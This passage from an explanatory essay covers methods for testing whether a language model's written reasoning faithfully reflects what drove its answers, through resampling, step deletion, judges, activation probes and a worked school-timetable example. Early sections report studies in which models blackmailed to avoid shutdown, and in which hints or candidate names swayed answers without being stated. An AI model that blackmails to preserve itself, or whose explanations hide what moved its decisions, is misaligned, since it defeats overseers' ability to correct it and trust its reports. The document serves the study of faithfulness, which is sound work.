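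The tiny divergences are hard to interpret by themselves. Two samples of 100 from the same evenly split choice would have a divergence of about 0.01 on average, just by chance. Smaller values are possible if nearly all continuations end the same way, or if the researchers pooled or smoothed their counts. The comparison with planning sentences is better evidence, because both kinds of sentence went through the same procedure.

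Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. A model could have such a motive without writing it down. The prompt also tells the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". That instruction remains when the sentence about survival is gone, so the model may not need the sentence. The result supports the narrower conclusion that stating the motive made little difference in this scenario.

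### Sentences in the model's own words

The same study compared inserted text with text the model produced itself, using sentences meant to discourage blackmail by expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or proposing an alternative. The inserted "off-policy" sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context, and they had little effect. To get "on-policy" sentences, the researchers sampled continuations at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended idea. These had much larger effects, and some reduced blackmail to zero. The pattern was similar in a whistleblowing scenario.

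This is good evidence that a failed edit doesn't show a step is unimportant. But the handwritten sentences also differed in content from the model's own. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while one of the model's was "However, that's speculative", an objection to the particular plan the model had just described. Some of the advantage of the model's sentences may come from being more specific.

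The contrast was also weaker in mathematics. The model continued as if nothing had changed after 32% of its own sentences and 9% of handwritten ones, compared with 11% and 25% respectively in the blackmail scenario. Mathematical corrections may depend less on context, so the case for resampling is probably stronger for reasoning in which handwritten edits are hardest to get right.

### Hints, job applications and refusals

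Macar and colleagues also resampled chains written in response to prompts that included a hint, a professor's supposed opinion. They chose 40 multiple-choice questions on which the hint made a model more likely to give a wrong answer, and for each they picked a chain that never mentioned the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the chain, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the chain they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual.

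So a hint can affect an answer through many small choices, without any single step being load-bearing in the causal sense. In the researchers' full collection of chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when a hint was present. If the head teacher's preference had influenced the school answer in this way, we might see only small effects when testing steps 1 to 7 separately.

Their third task was closer to an everyday argument. Qwen3-8B was given résumés for a mid-level IT job and answered whether to offer an interview. The researchers used eight prompts on which its answer was yes about 46% of the time. They generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate how each group changed the chance of a yes answer.

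For all eight résumés, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A remark that one candidate spoke English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the decision, because the earlier text had already settled it.

Some effects would be hard to guess from the wording. The researchers write that calling a candidate overqualified encouraged a no, but in their detailed results for four résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" raised the chance of a yes by about one percentage point. Those results don't include margins of error, so such small effects may be noise.

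The résumés were identical apart from the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, although the correlation was only 0.25. This hints at how a name can affect a decision without appearing as a reason, but the result comes from one small model and eight prompts.

Resampling reveals less when a model has nearly settled its decision from the start. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) studied whether models refuse or comply with requests, sampling eight responses from each of several points in the reasoning. On 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of requests, the model kept the decision it made with no reasoning. Du and colleagues found something similar when a cue influenced a model's moral judgements.

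### How many samples a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares how often the model answers nine with and without step 5, using *n* continuations on each side. If the probability of nine is *p* on both sides, the standard error of the difference, its typical chance variation, is

√[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

With *p* near one half and 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of the difference is √(0.005 + 0.005), or 0.1. An observed drop from 55% to 45% is therefore no larger than typical chance variation.

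To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest difference worth finding, *d*. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each side needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For a difference of 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 continuations on each side.

| Continuations on each side | Standard error | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
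|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 390 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 39,000 | 0.0036 | 0.01 |

The 100 continuations that Bogdan and colleagues used are enough to find a turning point like sentence 13, but would miss many smaller effects. Discarding replacements with the same meaning increases the number of continuations needed. If only 40% of replacements differ, getting 390 useful ones takes about 975 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ, so a step that the model nearly always writes again is very hard to test this way.

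Testing every sentence in a 144-sentence chain takes about 56,000 continuations, at 390 per sentence, even if the continuations that keep one sentence are reused as those that remove the next. If no sentence had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them.

Sampling in two rounds requires fewer continuations, about 11,000 in total. The first round uses 50 per sentence, and the second tests the five most promising sentences with 390 on each side. The second round must use new continuations because the highest scores in the first will partly reflect luck. This approach will miss some modest effects, so a researcher who cares about step 5 in particular should choose it in advance and give it the full sample.

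The model's uncertainty about its next word can be a misleading guide to where to sample. In one mathematics chain in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), six of the ten places chosen for high uncertainty came after the answer was settled. At those six, the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

These calculations assume that sampling is the only source of noise. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, replaced single words in solutions to school mathematics problems and measured the effect on the answer, mostly with 4 to 16 continuations for each version. Repeating identical requests with the same random settings changed whether the estimated effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the cases that counted. Small numerical differences in how the software processed the requests caused these changes, and a version of the software designed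 to prevent them gave identical results.

Averages over many words were mostly stable, but lists of the most important words changed from run to run. The same could happen to a list of load-bearing steps, so researchers should run the whole comparison twice and report how often a step moves on or off the list.

### Whether a replacement says the same thing

In prose, it's often unclear whether a replacement sentence has removed a reason or only reworded it, whereas in mathematics two sentences that state different values for the same quantity clearly disagree. Bogdan's and Macar's teams both measured the similarity between sentences with an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers that software can compare. This is fast and repeatable, but *Thought Anchors* set the cutoff at the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements. About half the replacements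 therefore counted as different, however much their meanings varied.

This kind of similarity also doesn't measure whether two sentences agree. An embedding model may rate "Pupils slept longer" and "pupils slept no longer" as close because they share nearly all their words, even though they contradict each other. "Teenagers got more rest once lessons began later" might get a lower score, even though it makes almost the same claim as step 5.

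A language model can instead judge whether each sentence implies the other. It should handle negation better, but it costs more and can also make mistakes. Grouping sentences, as in the résumé study, gives more data for each estimate but can put claims with different effects in the same group. For load-bearing steps, a sensible compromise is to use embeddings to find possible matches, a language model to judge the close cases, and people to check a sample without seeing the answers that followed.

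Checking the whole continuation is even harder. A model might write "Nearby schools tried nine. It helped." Neither sentence is very similar to step 5, but together they restore most of it, so a judge looking for restored content needs to read the passage as a whole rather than compare sentences one at a time.

Keeping only continuations in which the removed content never reappears can also distort the comparison. The content has fewer chances to reappear in a short continuation, and a continuation that never mentions sleep again may have moved on to buses for some other reason. Its answer then reflects the new topic as well as the missing step. Researchers can partly check for this by reporting how many continuations they excluded and how those differed from the rest in length and answers.

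### Scoring conclusions with no right answer

A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but a recommendation about school hours may be firm, hesitant or conditional. Researchers have several ways to turn such conclusions into numbers:

| Score | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed choice, such as interview or no interview | The direction of the decision | Misses changes in strength or conditions |
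| Categories chosen by a judge | Different kinds of response | Depends on the judge and the list of categories |
| A rating chosen by a judge | How strongly the model favours something | The wording of the instructions can shift the ratings |
| The log probability of the original conclusion | How strongly the text leads to those exact words | Can change when only the wording would change |

For blackmail, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, which keeps distinctions that a yes-or-no score would lose. But KL divergence does not depend on the order of the categories, so a shift from explicit blackmail to veiled threats can score the same as a shift all the way to acceptance. The judge also rated resistance from 0 to 10, and a measure based on that rating would distinguish these shifts.

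The log probability score, which AttriCoT uses, needs no judge and works well for measuring how much one written chain leads to one written conclusion. It is less suitable for resampled chains because the model may recommend the same thing in different words.

For most practical questions, a fixed choice is the best main score. The researcher can prompt the model to end with one starting time and count how often it names nine. A separate rating can record how firm the recommendation is. The prompt should use the same format with and without the step, because asking for a definite time may itself make the model more decisive.

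When a judge scores the conclusions, its mistakes increase the number of samples needed. If it mislabels 10% of conclusions in each direction, a true difference of 0.1 looks like 0.08, and each side needs about 610 continuations instead of 390. More samples won't correct a judge that favours nine whenever the text mentions sleep. The judge should therefore see only the conclusion, and people should check some of its labels from both sides of the comparison.

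## Comparing the reading of the text with the model's behaviour

Testing every sentence of one long chain of thought can take tens of thousands of continuations. Picking out the steps that influenced the answer by reading the text carefully would take much less computation if it worked, and several teams have checked whether people or language models can do this.

### Whether people can tell which steps mattered

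In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people with university degrees. Each answered 50 questions about chains of thought that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school mathematics problems. Each question marked a target step and four earlier steps, and participants had to pick the one earlier step whose deletion would change what the model wrote at the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

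Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, but that step was correct only 40% of the time.

An example in the paper suggests why this was so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four candidates gives this distance, but the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting the candidate with the distance changes little because the distance is still in the question, whereas deleting the correct choice changes what kind of sentence comes next.

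So someone could understand the support roles perfectly and still fail this test. The test also measures effects on a later sentence, not on the final answer, and the models solved all of these problems. The result is good evidence that people can't follow how one sentence leads a model to the next, but weaker evidence about steps that change answers.

### The advantage of a step

Du and colleagues measure effects on the answer itself. They borrow a quantity called advantage from reinforcement learning:

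*A* = *Q* − *V*.

*V* is the probability, just before a step, that the model will end with a particular answer, and *Q* is that probability just after the step. The step's advantage is *Q* − *V*. The check that found a wrong sign in a geometry solution had an advantage of 0.42. A negative advantage means that the step made the answer less likely. The KL divergence in *Thought Anchors* doesn't show whether a step made the answer more or less likely, and it can also grow when probabilities shift among other answers.

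The answer can be either the correct one or the one the model originally gave. Checking faithfulness requires the original answer, which also works for questions with no agreed solution, such as the school timetable question.

Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at each step. They used 180 mathematics problems and three small Qwen3 models, with ten responses to each problem. Fifty continuations are too few to detect small jumps, so they assumed that the probability stays level between jumps and pooled the continuations from the steps on each side of a jump. Pooling 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that it moved the answer's probability by more than 0.1 and they can locate the jump at that one step.

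The pooling seems to work well. When they chose consequential steps using half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the choices held up in the other half, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested each step separately.

About 2% of steps were consequential when Qwen3-1.7B answered without its thinking mode, and about 0.5% with it. The strict definition excludes about a quarter of the jumps that were large enough, because they could not be located at a single step. The method also handles gradual change badly. In simulations where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it usually attributed the climb to one of them. Such climbs were fairly uncommon in the mathematics data, but Macar and colleagues found that a hint's influence usually builds up gradually, so this weakness could matter more for informal arguments.

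### Whether language models can tell which steps mattered

Du and colleagues then asked four language models to estimate each step's advantage from the text. These judges received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on measured examples.

The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged steps that are consequential, averaged as the judge flags more steps. Guessing scores about 0.02. Even a perfect reader could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The researchers therefore estimated a noise ceiling by using half of the samples to predict the labels from the other half.

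| Reader | Responses | Score on held-out problems | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Incorrect | 0.28 to 0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Correct | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 |

The best untrained judge therefore reached a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped a lot with incorrect responses but much less with correct ones, perhaps because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one that states the answer, which is easy to spot.

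The largest judge had only 32 billion parameters, and scores rose with size, so a leading model might do better. But the trained critics barely improved with size, which suggests that much of the information isn't in the text. This makes sense because a step's advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, which the text doesn't show.

These tests used mathematics, and nobody checked whether judges could find the consequential steps in the responses from the cue test on everyday moral judgements. Du and colleagues ran that test with one response per prompt from a single small model. About 5% of the steps were consequential without the cue and 1.4% with it. The cue made consequential steps rarer even for the 37 stories on which the model already agreed with the cue. On the five stories where the model resisted the cue, the responses with and without it looked alike,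 though five stories are too few to show much.

### Ranking steps by a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text, may contain information that the text doesn't. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models and two sets of mathematics problems.

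They kept only problems that a model rarely solved without reasoning. They deleted sentences that gave away the answer, and everything after the point where the model could reach the answer. Then they removed the remaining steps one at a time, starting with those a ranking placed lowest. They put a step back if the model no longer got the right answer in at least four of five attempts, or if the model assigned too low a probability to the shortened text. A good ranking should leave few steps.

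The first ranking used activations to estimate how sensitive later steps were to each earlier one. The second came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked the steps after reading the text, and the third was random.

| Ranking | Core left on HARP problems | Core left on MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 23.0% to 28.1% of steps | 18.0% to 30.8% |
| Random | 24.1% to 32.1% | 21.8% to 33.4% |
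| Gemini reading the text | 31.7% to 41.4% | 31.4% to 42.5% |

Gemini did worse than the random ranking in all ten comparisons. The activations beat it in nine, but only by about two to four percentage points.

Gemini's poor result may come partly from its prompt, which was to identify the steps that were "load-bearing for the argument", and so to judge their support roles. A calculation can be essential to the written argument and still be removable, because the model can redo it. Gemini may therefore have judged the argument well but still ranked the steps badly for predicting which ones the model can do without.

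Nikankin and colleagues also trained small classifiers, called probes, to distinguish core steps from removable ones using the model's activations. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with at most about 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. Part of this gap is due to training, since Gemini had no labelled examples, but text classifiers trained on the same labels also did worse than the probes.

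The labels came from a ranking based on activations, so the result could have been circular. But probes trained on labels from the random ranking were still right 75% to 83% of the time. This is decent evidence that activations contain information about which steps a model can do without, at least in mathematics. Outside researchers can't use this method on models whose activations only the developer can see.

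### What written explanations do predict

A reader who can't identify the influential step may still learn something from the explanation as a whole. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps to predict its answer to a similar question. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts what it will say about a patient who differs in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

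(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, explanations reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when chains of thought replaced explanations written for the user. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

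But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It declined to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

This is the best evidence here on informal subjects, and it is fairly encouraging. But it doesn't show which steps mattered, because the predicting model sees the whole explanation. An explanation could also describe a model's habits accurately without having helped produce the answer.

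### The four outcomes

Since neither people nor language models can reliably find the influential steps by reading, support roles and causal roles need separate tests. Combining the results gives four outcomes:

| | Changing the step changes the answer | No measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| The step supports the conclusion | The answer depended on a step that the argument also needs or uses. This is evidence of faithfulness for that step. | The step is part of a case for the answer, but its influence is unknown. |
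| The step doesn't support the conclusion | Something in the text moved the answer without being a reason for it. | The step is probably background, and a reader can set it aside. |

A step that affects the answer without supporting it isn't always a problem. For example, the suggestion to convert a base-16 number to decimal led a model to a better method. It would be more worrying if the words "since 1974" made a model more likely to choose nine o'clock, because a reader of the school argument wouldn't guess that the date had mattered.

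Even when a step supports the conclusion and changing it changes the answer, the size of the effect depends on the test. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had a small model look up chains of invented facts and state each intermediate result. Replacing a result in the text changed the final answer as predicted in 88% of cases, while replacing only the activations there did so in 77%. They conclude that editing text overstates how much the model relies on its steps. This may be partly right, but changing the activations for the underlying fact in the question worked only 83% of the time, so some of the gap probably reflects the limits of replacing activations.

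The four outcomes also cover only what the model wrote. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and personality, but never gender. Deleting sentences from those explanations could not have revealed the influence of gender, which the researchers found only by changing the question.

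### Why a missing effect doesn't prove unfaithfulness

A response can be faithful even if its main reason has no measured effect. Du and colleagues use a logical expression as an example. If the expression is "(true or false) and true", the written argument needs the step that evaluates the brackets. But a capable model that continues from just before that step evaluates them correctly every time, so *V* and *Q* are both 1 and the step's advantage is zero.

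*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) makes a related distinction between removing steps, which tests whether a model needs its reasoning, and inserting errors, which tests whether wrong reasoning still constrains what comes next. The model might not need the step about the brackets, but an error inserted there could still constrain what follows.

Du and colleagues also derive a formula that shows how repetition hides an effect. If *p* is the probability that the model writes the step when it continues from that point, then

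effect compared with writing something else = *A* / (1 − *p*).

In the earlier resampling example, the model answered nine 80% of the time with step 5 in place and 68% of the time overall, so the advantage was 0.12. It repeated the claim in 60% of continuations, so dividing 0.12 by the remaining 0.4 gives an effect of 0.30. If it had repeated the claim 99% of the time, the same effect would have produced an advantage of only 0.003, too small to detect with any practical number of samples. Dividing by 0.01 would also magnify the noise, so the formula couldn't recover the effect reliably.

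Another reason may also be enough to keep the answer the same, as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge, and removing steps together can reveal this.

Or the answer may be nearly certain before the reasoning starts. In the mathematics tests, 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, and thinking mode raised that share to 61%. Later steps can do little to raise a probability that is already close to 1, although the written reasons may still be accurate.

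A response gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness when it leaves out something that changed the answer, as with the nursing candidates. An answer that stays the same when all the stated reasons are false also counts against the response, particularly if the model would have given a different answer to a question in which those reasons really were false.

### The complete check

The following procedure combines the reading of an argument with experiments on the model that wrote it.

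1. Have the model answer the question many times, both with written reasoning and without it, and choose one response to examine. A typical response is best for learning about the model, while a disputed one may matter more to the people affected. If the model almost always gives the same answer without reasoning, expect most of the later tests to find nothing.

2. Divide the response into steps and add any unstated warrants, marked as supplied. Smaller steps separate the reasons better but require more tests. If anyone wants to move a boundary after seeing a result, the division wasn't finished.

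3. Ask at least five people to judge each step's support role independently, before they see any experimental results. Choose how sure they must be before they accept the conclusion. If they divide into two groups with different views, keep both sets of judgements and don't average them.

4. Draw a support map and use it to predict which removals should change the answer. Few budgets allow every combination, so choose the most informative ones now. A prediction that would fit any result needs rewriting.

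5. Resample from just before each chosen step, and calculate its advantage for the original answer. Decide how similar a new sentence must be to count as the same step. If the model nearly always writes the step again, this stage says little about it. If the list of influential steps changes when the test is repeated, the samples are too small.

6. Edit the original response by removing a step, reversing it and paraphrasing it. Delete any sentence that states the answer. Having the model answer immediately prevents it from repairing the text, while letting it continue is more natural. The edit has failed if the model comments on it, or if the paraphrase changes the answer as often as the reversal does.

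7. Remove steps together. Take out each reason as a whole, then one step from every reason, and finally all the steps. As a control, remove the same number of steps that the map treats as unimportant. If the control changes the answer too, the model may be reacting to missing text.

8. Change the question to look for influences that the response doesn't mention. Good candidates are hints, names and the user's stated preferences. Check that the new question differs from the old one in only one relevant way.

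9. Assign each step and each group of steps to one of the four outcomes, then write a verdict that includes the margins of error and any explanations that remain possible. If the verdict is "unfaithful" and the only evidence is a lack of effects, go back to stages 7 and 8.

### The school example

The figures in this example are invented. A user describes the school, the survey and the buses, mentions that the head teacher favours nine, and asks whether lessons should start at eight, half past eight or nine. The model writes steps 1 to 7 and answers nine. It gives the same answer in 90% of 400 new responses, compared with 62% when it answers without written reasoning, so the reasoning could be affecting the answer.

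Five annotators judge the steps from the standpoint of a governor who wants to be 70% sure. One thinks school hours should follow parents' working hours, so doesn't count the sleep evidence as support. Of the other four, two think either the sleep evidence or the bus saving is enough on its own, and two think the conclusion needs the sleep evidence.

When the researchers resample from just before step 5, the model makes the same claim again in 340 of 400 continuations, and the advantage is only 0.01. This is the warning sign from stage 5, so they edit the original response instead. They delete step 8, remove one other step at a time, and have the model answer immediately, 400 times for each version:

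| Step removed | Annotators who count it as support | Answers of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 92% |
| 1 (since 1974) | 0 of 5 | 92% |
| 2 (6.4 hours of sleep) | 4 of 5 | 90% |
| 3 (response rate) | 2 of 5 | 91% |
| 4 (short sleep harms learning) | 4 of 5 | 91% |
| 5 (nearby schools) | 4 of 5 | 89% |
| 6 (bus saving) | 5 of 5 | 90% |
| 7 (breakfast room) | 2 of 5 | 91% |

The largest drop is three percentage points, with a margin of error of about four. Someone who stopped here might call all seven steps decorative. But the map predicts that the sleep evidence and the bus saving could each replace the other, so the researchers had already planned to remove steps 5 and 6 together:

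| Change to the response | Answers of nine |
|---|---|
| Step 5 paraphrased (control) | 91% |
| Steps 1 and 7 removed (control) | 91% |
| Step 5 reversed: pupils slept no longer | 76% |
| Steps 2 to 5 removed | 87% |
| Steps 5 and 6 removed | 66% |
| Steps 2 to 6 removed | 63% |
| All seven steps removed | 62% |

Removing steps 5 and 6 together lowers the share by 26 points, although removing step 5 alone lowers it by only three and removing step 6 alone by only two. Removing two unimportant steps has almost no effect, so missing text doesn't explain the drop. The model's behaviour is much like the reading of the two annotators who thought that either reason was enough. Reversing step 5 also has a clear effect, which shows that the step's content influences the model even though removing the step alone changes little.

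The researchers then delete the head teacher's preference from the question and collect 400 new responses. The share of responses that answer nine falls from 90% to 70%. Only 3% of the responses to the original question mention the head teacher, and the response under examination isn't one of them. When the researchers delete the preference but keep the original seven steps, the share is 88%, close to the original 92%. The preference therefore seems to affect the answer mostly by changing which reasons the model writes.

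A reasonable verdict would be:

Removing one step from each of the sleep and bus reasons lowered the share of answers for nine by 26 points (95% interval: 21 to 31), so the answer depended on the two reasons together. Either reason was nearly enough without the other, so the small effects of removing single steps don't count against the response. The response is therefore accurate about these two influences, but it omits a third, the head teacher's preference, which raised the share by 20 points (15 to 25).

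The intervals cover only sampling error. The facts about sleep and buses stayed in the question throughout, so the tests may understate how much the model relied on them. The tests also can't separate the contributions of steps 2, 4 and 5, and the influence of steps 3 and 7 remains unknown. The result for the head teacher describes the model's responses in general, so an influence on this particular response is likely but not certain.

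Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor, and this response probably fails that standard. But a governor who only wants to know whether the reasons about sleep and buses affected the recommendation can be fairly confident that they did.
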